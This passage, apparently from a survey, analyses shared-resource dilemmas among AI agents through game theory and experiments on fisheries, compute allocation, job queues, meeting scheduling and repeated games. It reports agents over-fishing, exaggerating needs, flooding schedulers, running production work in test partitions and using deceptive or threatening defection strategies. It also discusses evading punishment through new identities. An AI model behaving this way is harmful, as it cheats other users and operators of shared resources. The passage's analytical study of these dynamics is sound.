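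The calculation also assumed that play never ends, but the actual runs lasted 24 rounds. Suppose three agents each switched off enough to hold the reserve steady if all four did the same, but the fourth switched off nothing. Under the experiment's regrowth rule, the reserve would still be about a third full after 24 rounds. The fourth agent would have had all its electricity without suffering from the damage, so greed was present in the actual runs. It is less clear whether fear was. An agent that cut back while the other three did not would delay the collapse by about three rounds, and would gain roughly as much from the delay as it had given up. Over 24 rounds, the game was therefore near the border between a prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

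The agents didn't know how long the run would last, so neither horizon is obviously right. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same result. Gemini did better with more reasoning, which suggests that poor planning was part of its problem.

### The fishing experiments

The best-known earlier test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its main version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if fewer than 5 tons remain. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty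 the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to balance present catches against future ones. Over-fishing still benefits an agent as long as the others help to repair the damage. Because the fish double, each extra ton that an agent takes from a full lake leaves 2 tons fewer next month. If the five agents make up the loss by cutting their next catches equally, the agent that over-fished gives up only 0.4 tons for each extra ton it took. If nobody adjusts, a single extra catch of 10 tons, followed by normal catches of 10 tons each, empties the lake in the fourth month.

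Most of the 15 models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, never kept the resource going for 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs, including runs of two other versions of the game, about grazing and pollution. Much of the failure seems to come from poor reasoning rather than temptation. When a model had to choose a sustainable catch alone, it succeeded at most 30 per cent of the time. When Piatti and colleagues told agents how much each could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount, groups survived four months longer on average, even though the payoffs had not changed.

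Learning by trial and error can lead to the same collapse. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained simple learning programs on a version of the fishery. Programs that each learned from their own catch asked for an average of 48 tons from a full lake and emptied it in the first month, even though they gave the next month a weight of 0.9. When the other four ask for that much, the lake empties whatever the fifth does, and holding back only leaves more for the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained programs to find the catch that would be best if they all took it. These took 10 tons each and kept the lake full, but the method assumes that every agent uses it and offers no defence against one that doesn't.

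Newer language models do better when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each of five agents needed 7 tons a round to avoid starving. When the sustainable catch was 50 tons, 52.5 per cent of groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. This rose to 75 per cent when the agents could write and vote on binding rules, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the sustainable catch dropped to 28 tons, less than the 35 the group needed, almost every group failed with or without rules. That failure is weak evidence about the temptation to over-fish, because restraint alone could not have fed all five agents.

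In a worked example in *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents reason about their roles and whether they are competing for the same thing before they act. In the first month, each takes 10 tons without anyone proposing it.

### What one uncooperative agent does to a group

In these experiments, all the agents usually had the same instructions. Piatti and colleagues also gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The share of groups that survived fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one surviving group, the newcomer took a large first catch, then cut back after discussions with the others.

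Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested more determined defectors. They put one uncooperative agent in each group of four and gave it one of six strategies: open greed, deception, threats, harsh punishment of others, grabbing early to set the terms, or panic buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several plans for each strategy, picked the most effective, and revised it after every round. The table compares fully cooperative groups with the average across the six strategies.

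| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Greed and early grabbing destroyed the resource fastest. Deception took longer, and the punishing agent did the least damage because it acted only after another agent broke its limit. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' description of cooperative groups as perfectly stable holds only for the two GPT models. Mistral 7B's groups collapsed in the first month even without a saboteur.

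The groups were fragile, but the results don't show that defecting benefited the defector. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 tons in cooperative groups to 48 in groups with a defector. The study's measure of inequality implies that the agent with the largest catch took no more than about 55 per cent of the total, or roughly 105 tons. The defector therefore probably caught less on average than it would have by cooperating, although individual strategies may have done better. The plans were designed partly to be persuasive and faithful to the assigned strategy, so an agent free to pursue its own catch might have chosen differently.

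### Asking for a share of a fixed amount

Computing power doesn't regrow, and a system often divides it by asking agents what they need. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents request shares of 100 compute units in a single round. Each agent could see the needs of all four. If the requests totaled more than 100, the system scaled them down by the same proportion.

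Under this rule, an agent can gain by exaggerating its needs. Suppose four agents each need 28 units and ask for 28, so that each gets 25. If one agent asks for 30 instead, it gets 26.3 and the others get 24.6 each. If all four ask for 30, each gets 25 again, the same as when all were honest. Exaggerating is the dominant strategy here, but it creates a prisoner's dilemma only if it also wastes units or diverts them from more valuable work.

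In one condition, the system cut every request above 30 to 30 without telling the agents the number. In another, the agents knew that the limit was 30. The measure was how often agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30. Among agents told to maximise their own principal's payoff, revealing the limit raised this count from 0 to 7 of 256 decisions. Among agents told to maximise the group's total welfare, it rose from 2 to 16. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both counts to zero.

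Revealing the limit didn't change how the system divided the units. The extra requests were more common among agents serving the group than among self-interested agents, the opposite of what would be expected if temptation had caused them. Abdullah X suggests that the limit acted as a focal point, much as people's estimates drift towards a figure they have just seen. The effect was small, since about 94 per cent of the decisions by agents serving the group still avoided the limit.

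A larger distortion appeared when there was no limit. GPT-4.1 Mini agents achieved 99.7 per cent of the possible efficiency when told to serve their own principals, but only 82.5 per cent when told to serve the group. Some reasoned that a group objective justified asking for enough to meet the whole system's demand, and several made such requests at once. Abdullah X found this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. If it holds up, telling agents to serve the group can cause over-use when they misunderstand what the group needs from them.

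## When does optimising its own schedule pay an agent at the others' expense?

Suppose two agents share a server that can complete 100 jobs an hour, and each agent's payoff is the number of its own jobs completed in an hour. Neither can reserve a slot, so each has to keep asking whether the server is free, which is called polling. If one agent polls fast and the other slowly, three quarters of the completed jobs belong to the fast poller. But answering a fast poller uses capacity that could have completed 20 jobs an hour.

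| | B polls slowly | B polls fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A polls slowly** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A polls fast** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

The payoffs T, R, P and S are 60, 50, 30 and 20 jobs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains 10 jobs by polling fast and B loses 30. If only A polls fast, it can truthfully report a 20 per cent rise in its own output, even though the server's total output has fallen by 20 per cent.

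### Changing the overhead or the priority rule

Let h be the capacity, in jobs, that each fast poller uses up, and let s be the share of completed jobs that a lone fast poller gets. T is s(100 − h), R is 50, P is 50 − h, and S is (1 − s)(100 − h). An agent gains s(100 − h) − 50 by polling fast, whatever the other agent does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain and h are both positive.

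| Change | h | s | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3/4 | 60, 50, 30, 20 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Polling uses no capacity | 0 | 3/4 | 75, 50, 50, 25 | contest |
| Polling uses more capacity | 40 | 3/4 | 45, 50, 10, 15 | Harmony |
| Server divides jobs equally | 20 | 1/2 | 40, 50, 30, 40 | Harmony |

If polling uses no capacity, both agents poll fast and each still completes 50 jobs. One agent can gain only what the other loses, so they compete but don't face a prisoner's dilemma.

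Making polling more wasteful can also end the dilemma. Once h exceeds 33, a lone fast poller wastes so much capacity that its three-quarter share of what remains is less than the 50 jobs it would get without polling fast. Changing the priority rule is safer, because if the server divides its jobs equally regardless of how often each agent polls, an agent never gains by polling fast, even when doing so wastes very little.

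Adding agents can also change the game. Suppose five agents share the server, and each fast poller gets slots three times as often as a slow one and still uses up 20 jobs' worth of capacity.

| Others polling fast | A's jobs if it polls slowly | A's jobs if it polls fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Fast polling is no longer the dominant strategy, because five fast pollers would leave no capacity. But an agent still gains by switching to fast polling until four are doing it, and the server then completes 20 jobs an hour instead of 100. A queue can therefore lose most of its throughput even when the agents are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

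### Agents that flooded a job queue

In the run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment mentioned earlier, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. That ratio doesn't show how much capacity the agents wasted, because an agent that polls 30 times a second while it waits an hour for a slot makes 108,000 requests even if the server is working at full capacity throughout. To call the game a prisoner's dilemma, we would need to know how many jobs the system would have accepted if every agent had polled slowly. If it would still have accepted about 117, fast polling didn't reduce the number of jobs the group got accepted.

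One would also need to know what a lone slow poller and a lone fast poller would each get. An experimenter could measure this by scripting one agent's behaviour. One would also need to know whether each agent was trying to finish its own jobs or to raise the group's total. Anthropic's account gives none of these figures.

Anthropic instead explains the flood by saying that copies of one model tend to act alike in similar circumstances. It lists the flood alongside a case in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of code. It suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on a protocol, but cautions that success would depend on their prompts and motivations. An agreement might be enough if the agents flooded the queue only because they all had the same idea, but in a prisoner's dilemma each agent would still gain by breaking it.

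Fast polling also occurs outside experiments. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, analysed activity on Harvard's research computing cluster in July 2026. Users running coding agents were 19.5 per cent of those observed but submitted 55.8 per cent of the jobs. Agents queried the scheduler 3.18 times per job, compared with 1.87 times for people, and the ratio reached 14 to 1 among the heaviest users. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the people who use agents and those who don't.

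Polling this cluster probably doesn't move a job up the queue, because priority depends on factors such as how long the job has waited and how much its research group has used. The agent only learns sooner that a job has finished, while the extra load affects everyone. This could be a prisoner's dilemma with a very small temptation to defect, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure the delay polling caused. They suggest that the cluster notify agents when a job's status changes, which would remove most of the reason to poll.

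### When agents need to choose differently

Some scheduling problems have no dominant action. Suppose two agents have 40 jobs each and must choose between a morning and an evening slot, each with room for 50 jobs. If they choose different slots, each completes 40 jobs. If they choose the same one, each completes 25. Each agent's best choice is the slot the other doesn't take, so once they agree on who takes which slot, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

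The best-known version with more agents is the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language models played it over 30 to 100 rounds. In the main comparison, four agents each decided whether to request a unit of a resource with a capacity of two. An agent won a point if it requested and no more than two agents did so in total, or if it stayed away and more than two requested. Otherwise it lost a point. Requesting was therefore better if at most one other agent requested, and staying away was better if all three others did.

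Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had tossed a coin, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe, but they acknowledge that their runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts. Among groups of three larger-model agents sharing a capacity of one, the overload rate was 25 per cent when all were told to be cautious and 89 per cent when all were told to be optimistic.

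Coin tossing is also a misleading standard for agents told to maximise their own points. Against three coin-tossers, an agent wins half the time by requesting but only one time in eight by staying away. In the equilibrium where all four agents are equally likely to request, each does so about 65 per cent of the time, and they overload the resource in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this figure. The larger models exceeded it, but the scoring rule also has equilibria in which three agents always request, because any of them that withdrew would lose a point for staying away. Much of the overload may therefore have come from the scoring rule rather than poor reasoning.

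### Identical agents on two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, separated self-interest from the tendency to make the same choice. In their main test, nine agents each had one job left and one round to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. All nine read the same prompt, which included a record of a recent success at A, and each was told to complete its own job.

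With four of the five models, all or nearly all the agents chose A, so the group completed about six jobs while B stood idle. This was not a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that switched to B would have helped both itself and the group. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of getting a place there but is certain to get one at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents made the opposite mistake and sent most of their jobs to B, the smaller server.

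Ezaki and colleagues calculate that nine agents choosing independently could complete 7.40 jobs on average if they all chose server A with the same optimal probability. Self-interested agents in equilibrium would complete 7.29, about a tenth of a job fewer. Most of the loss came from agents concentrating on one server.

The researchers then added a number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

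| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when they shared a number and in 158 of 216 when their numbers differed. Different numbers helped because they led some members of each group to choose B while the rest chose A. Haiku agents ignored the numbers, but when explicit instructions assigned a server to each range of numbers, the agents followed the instructions exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

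Giving all the agents the same information can even make them move back and forth together. In another test with both servers working, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

Agents also left capacity idle when a server had recovered but the status report still listed it as down. Twelve agents were competing for two places at the other server, so if all of them went there, each had a one-in-six chance of getting a place. An agent had little to lose by trying the recovered server, yet none did in 1,152 decisions unless the prompt explained that the server might recover.

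### Exaggerating needs

A scheduler often has to rely on what agents declare about their jobs. Suppose two agents each submit one job per round, and each job is equally likely to be urgent or routine. Going first saves an agent 12 minutes on an urgent job and 4 minutes on a routine one. The scheduler runs a job marked urgent before one marked routine, and picks the order at random if both are marked the same. The table shows the average number of minutes an agent saves per round.

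| Payoff | What the agents do | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| T | this agent marks everything urgent, the other is honest | 6 |
| R | both are honest | 5 |
| P | both mark everything urgent | 4 |
| S | this agent is honest, the other marks everything urgent | 3 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. If both agents exaggerate, the marks no longer show which jobs are urgent, and routine jobs go ahead of urgent ones half the time.

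People have long gamed the schedulers of shared computing clusters. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a scheduling rule in *Dominant Resource Fairness* partly to prevent this, and Ghodsi and colleagues described two cases in a talk on the work. One cloud provider had separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" work, the two stages of a common kind of data processing. Users who found the map quota was low ran map work in slots meant for reduce work. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for, say, 80 per cent of the time, and some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. The loops wasted machine time, whereas the disguised map work may only have shifted capacity from one user to another.

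Coding agents show signs of similar behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that agents sent 1.07 per cent of their jobs to the part of the Harvard cluster set aside for tests, while people sent 0.29 per cent of theirs. Agents run more trials, so the difference alone doesn't show abuse, but the researchers also saw agents running production work there. They warn that if the cluster gave priority to short trials, an agent could divide a long computation into five-minute jobs and save its progress between them. The agent would get faster service, but the scheduler would have many more jobs to manage.

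### A rule that makes honesty pay

When agents share a single resource, max-min fairness removes the incentive to exaggerate their needs. This rule gives every agent an equal share, except that an agent that needs less gets only what it needs and the others divide the rest. In the earlier example, where four agents each needed 28 of 100 compute units, an agent would gain nothing by asking for 30, because it would get 25 either way.

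Dominant Resource Fairness extends this rule to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest fraction of the total supply, and the rule equalises users' shares of their dominant resources. Suppose users A and B share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A's dominant resource is memory and B's is processors. The rule lets A run 3 tasks and B run 2, so A gets two thirds of the memory and B gets two thirds of the processors.

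If B falsely claims to need 2 gigabytes per task, it still gets 6 processors and runs 2 tasks. If it claims to need 4 processors per task instead of 3, it still gets 6, but only enough memory for 1.5 tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues compare their rule with a market rule in which users start with equal shares and trade. Under that rule, B's false claim about memory would raise its output from 1.64 to 1.8 tasks and cut A's from 4.09 to 3.6.

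Ghodsi and colleagues call a rule strategy-proof if no user can get a better allocation by lying about its needs. Honest reporting is then at least weakly dominant, so an agent has no incentive to lie even if it doesn't trust the others or value their work.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that real clusters don't always meet. The model treats a cluster as one pool of resources. Wang, Li and Liang (2014) point out in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* that the resulting allocation may not fit on separate machines. If one server has 1 processor and 14 gigabytes of memory and the other has 8 processors and 4 gigabytes, A can run only 2 of its 3 tasks. Their version for unequal servers prevents even a group of users from gaining by lying together.

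Another difficulty is that jobs arrive and finish over time. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) argues that strategy-proofness therefore has to be reconsidered, since users care about how soon a job finishes and not only about their share at one moment. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, reports that users can get more under the original rule by inflating their demands. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that lying can't help in their model, so this strategy presumably relies on conditions the model doesn't cover.

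The rule also doesn't stop a user from pretending to be two users. If B registered twice in the example above, it would run 2.4 tasks in total instead of 2, while A would run 1.8 instead of 3. This matters for AI agents because they are easy to copy. The Harvard cluster limits the problem by tracking past use by research group, so extra copies draw on the same allowance.

*AgentRM* (2026) uses Dominant Resource Fairness to divide processing slots, tokens and memory among AI agents. Whether such a system needs to be strategy-proof depends on whom the agents serve. *An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) notes that cooperative users don't need a strategy-proof system. Agents that work to increase one operator's total output have no reason to exaggerate their needs.

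### Assistants that schedule meetings

Agents that manage calendars for different people face a similar problem, because each knows things about its own user that the others can't check. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents, each with a private calendar. Three of the agents had to agree on a slot for each meeting, and sometimes had to move their users' other commitments to make room. When some commitments were more disruptive to move than others, the seven models tested scheduled between 77 and 84 per cent of their meetings.

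GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its users' calendars, mentioning their costs or constraints 6 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the other models. Its users did not benefit from this. Their avoidable costs averaged 1.49 per game, compared with averages of 0.24 to 0.59 for the other models, on a scale where moving one commitment costs between 1 and 3. The prompt told agents not to share their cost figures and to describe difficulties only in general terms, so GPT-5.4 Mini may have been following instructions unusually strictly.

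Zou and colleagues assumed in their test that agents would report truthfully, and they leave deliberate misreporting to future work. An agent could gain by falsely claiming that its user's commitment can't move. Suppose a meeting is worth 4 to each of two users, but one of them has to move a commitment, which reduces that user's payoff by 2. If both agents are honest and toss a coin, each user gets 3 on average. If one agent lies, its user gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both lie, there is no meeting and both get 0. This is a game of chicken, so an agent that expects the other to refuse to move does better by giving way.

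The risk is greatest where agents share the most information. One simple program in the study had participants send all their costs to the organiser, which picked the lowest-cost slot. The program scheduled every meeting, with an average avoidable cost of 0.32 when costs varied. But the organiser could not detect an agent that overstated its costs to make others move instead.

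## Does defection still pay when the same agents meet again?

An assistant that gets its way over this week's meeting may have to arrange another with the same assistants next week. In most of the games so far, the agents meet only once. If they meet again, an agent that defects today may lose more later than it gains now.

Suppose agents A and B share the test server, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 changes an hour, and that after each hour they share it for another hour with probability δ. On average, they will then share it for δ/(1 − δ) more hours, which is one hour if this continuation probability is 0.5 and nine hours if it is 0.9.

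### Grim trigger

Under a strategy called grim trigger, B holds back until A floods the queue once, and then floods it in every later hour. If A floods now, it immediately gains T − R, or 2 changes. Both agents flood from then on, so A loses R − P in every later hour, which is also 2 changes. Flooding therefore doesn't pay if

(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

This rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A has no reason to flood the queue if it expects at least one more hour with B. B's threat is credible because once both agents expect constant flooding, neither gains by stopping alone.

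### Tit-for-tat

B could instead use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Flooding in every hour gives A the same payoffs as it would against grim trigger, so the first condition still applies. But A can now also flood once, hold back while B retaliates, and then return to joint restraint. Over those two hours it gets T and then S, instead of R twice. This doesn't pay if δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, which gives a second condition:

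δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

On the test server this is 2/3. The same condition rules out flooding every other hour, which only repeats the exchange.

The second condition is stricter when greed exceeds fear, as it does on the test server. The two thresholds are the same when greed equals fear, as in a donation game, where both are c/b. The table gives the lowest δ at which each strategy can sustain cooperation in some of the earlier examples.

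| Example | T, R, P, S | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping facts, one minute to write | 10, 9, 0, −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Polling a shared server | 60, 50, 30, 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Swapping facts, mild ranking | 10, 5, 0, −5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sharing API credits | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flooding the test server | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Groups can use grim trigger too. If the three code reviewers all permanently stop reviewing once one shirks, the threshold is 0.5. For 30 agents clearing a backlog of fixed value, it rises to 0.66. However, this punishes every agent, not only the shirker.

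### A known last round

Suppose both agents know that the server will shut down after ten hours. In the tenth hour they have no future cooperation to protect, so both flood the queue. Both can foresee this, and since nothing they do in the ninth hour will change it, they flood the queue then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth hour and so on back to the first. The argument fails if the agents don't know which hour will be the last.

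The argument holds only if each agent expects the other to follow it at every step. If A thinks B might use tit-for-tat until near the end, A can do better by cooperating for a while too.

Even with an uncertain ending, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If B floods the queue every hour whatever A does, A only loses by holding back. Repetition adds a cooperative equilibrium alongside this one, which makes the choice of strategy a stag hunt. Suppose A is choosing between grim trigger and constant flooding, and thinks B is choosing between the same two strategies. When δ is 0.6, A does better with grim trigger only if it believes B is at least 50 per cent likely to use grim trigger too. The required likelihood falls to 20 per cent when δ is 0.75 and to 6 per cent when δ is 0.9. Cooperation is therefore possible but risky when δ is only just above the threshold.

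### What mistakes do to retaliation

Agents can also defect by accident, for instance when a faulty script resubmits the same job many times. Under grim trigger, one slip ends cooperation for good. If each agent slips in 1 per cent of hours, the first slip comes after about 50 hours on average, compared with about five hours if each slips in 10 per cent.

Two agents playing tit-for-tat recover slowly from a slip. If A floods by mistake, B floods in the next hour, while A copies B's earlier restraint and holds back. They then take turns flooding, and each averages 2.5 changes an hour instead of 3. Another slip may restore cooperation or lead both to flood every hour. In the long run, the two agents spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table and average only 2.25 changes an hour each, however rare the slips are.

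If an agent's tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, the agent would do better to ignore the mistake, provided δ is above 2/3. Generous tit-for-tat ignores some defections. But B can't be too generous, because a deliberate defection gains A 2 changes, and A loses 3 afterwards only if B retaliates. To deter A, B has to retaliate at least two thirds of the time when δ is close to 1, and at least 74 per cent of the time when δ is 0.9.

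### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous through two computer tournaments, reported in 1980. He invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. In the second, the players didn't know how long a match would last. The announced chance of ending after each move was 0.346 per cent, so δ was above 0.99, far above either threshold.

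Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on average score, by cooperating with the many entries willing to cooperate. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen in 31 per cent. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat, and that some lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong. Tit-for-tat is therefore a good strategy among mostly cooperative players who rarely make mistakes, but not the best everywhere.

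The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* suggests dividing one large dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end. Two agents with twenty facts each could swap them one at a time, so that an agent that stopped sending would soon stop receiving. If both knew that there would be exactly twenty swaps, however, each would have a reason to defect on the last one, and therefore on every earlier one.

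### Agents that change names, lose memory or multiply

The thresholds assume that the agents will meet again, that B will recognise A and remember what it did, and that A cares about the later loss. These conditions often fail for AI agents. Anthropic observes that they currently have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

Let q be the probability, from one round to the next, that B can still link A to its past defection. Suppose the two go back to cooperating if B loses track. The punishment then lasts only while the agents keep meeting and B keeps track, so δq replaces δ in both conditions. If δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5, δq is 0.45, and flooding the test server pays even though the agents can expect nine more hours together.

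An agent that can take a new name after every defection brings q close to zero. Its partners can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also penalizes honest newcomers.

The effect of a reset depends on which agent loses its memory. Wiping B's memory lowers q, but wiping A's doesn't, because B can still punish A. It may, however, change whether A has a reason to avoid that punishment. If A's payoff is its score on the current task, losses after that task don't count, and the relevant δ is the chance of another round before the task ends. If its payoff is its principal's interest, a later loss counts in full, even if it falls on a fresh copy of A that doesn't remember the defection.

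Copying an agent can weaken or strengthen its incentive to cooperate. An operator that discards an agent with a bad record and starts a fresh copy has in effect given it a new name. But suppose ten copies of A each share a server with B under a single name, and B holds all of them responsible for what any one does. The copies then lose ten times as much in later rounds from a single defection, so the grim trigger threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.09. However, copies of one model tend to act alike. If all ten defect at once, the immediate gain is also ten times as large, and the threshold returns to 0.5.

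### Do language models respond to the chance of another round?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt included the probability that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

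| δ | Relative to the thresholds | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | above both | 85 | 88 |
| 0.75 | above both | 77 | 87 |
| 0.25 | below both | 2 | 96 |

As the theory suggests, Gemini almost stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end too soon for future rounds to deter defection. But GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever, on 96 per cent of its moves. That figure rests on only about 120 moves, because GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two of the five phases when δ was 0.25. After each phase of a tournament, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

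Comparing models with people also gives mixed results. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated, with six models, an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run with students. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the thresholds were 0.54 for grim trigger and 0.64 for tit-for-tat. Some matches continued after each round with a stated probability, while others had a known number of rounds equal to the average length of the first kind. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

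| Length of match | People | Six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10 | 16 | 38 | 0 |
| δ = 0 | 9 | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Two rounds | 10 | 21 | 25 | 0 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 100 | 2 |
| Four rounds | 21 | 24 | 31 | 2 |
| δ = 0.75 | 38 | 38 | 99 | 1 |

People cooperated more when δ was higher and when the ending was uncertain rather than known. Many cooperated even at δ = 0.5, which is below both thresholds. On average, the models also cooperated more when the ending was uncertain, but a higher δ made little difference to them.

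The first two rows describe the same game, because a match with δ = 0 always ends after one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned a continuation probability, even though it was zero. The models seem to have responded more to the wording than to the probability. Individual models also differed widely from the average. When the ending was uncertain, Claude 3.5 nearly always cooperated, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 almost never did. Constant defection is consistent with the theory if a player expects the other to defect, but two such players each earn 35 points a round instead of the 65 they could have earned by cooperating.

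A second comparison, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), found that models did at least as well as the best classic strategies. It is weak evidence about how models compare with people, because it had only ten human players and its text is inconsistent about which adapted faster when the opponent changed strategy.

*Nicer than Humans*, by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, reported this insensitivity to the horizon in 2024. *CoopEval* (2026) reproduced the result with newer models, whose cooperation in repeated games didn't depend on δ or on how much history they saw. *Nicer than Humans* also found that some early language models were more cooperative than people typically are. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four more recent models from three companies and found a bias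 towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This bias helps when δ is high, but exposes an agent to exploitation when δ is low.

The tournaments and the comparison with Dal Bó's students varied δ but not the payoffs. Even Gemini may therefore have followed a rough rule, such as defecting in short games, instead of comparing the gain from defecting with the later loss. An experimenter could test this by holding δ at 0.6 and raising T until the threshold for cooperation exceeded 0.6.

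### Longer memory can make cooperation worse

If no agent can see the past, nobody can retaliate, and defection is dominant again however high δ is. But agents need very little memory to retaliate. With tit-for-tat they only have to remember the last round, and with grim trigger only whether anyone has ever defected. An agent with a longer record can still use either strategy, so in theory more memory shouldn't hurt.

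In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models that are free to download. Two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 300 points, a reward of 200 and a punishment of 100, which again puts the grim trigger threshold at 0.5. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and instructed them to maximise their long-run total. Matches could last up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

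| Model | No history | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 36 | 17 | 21 |
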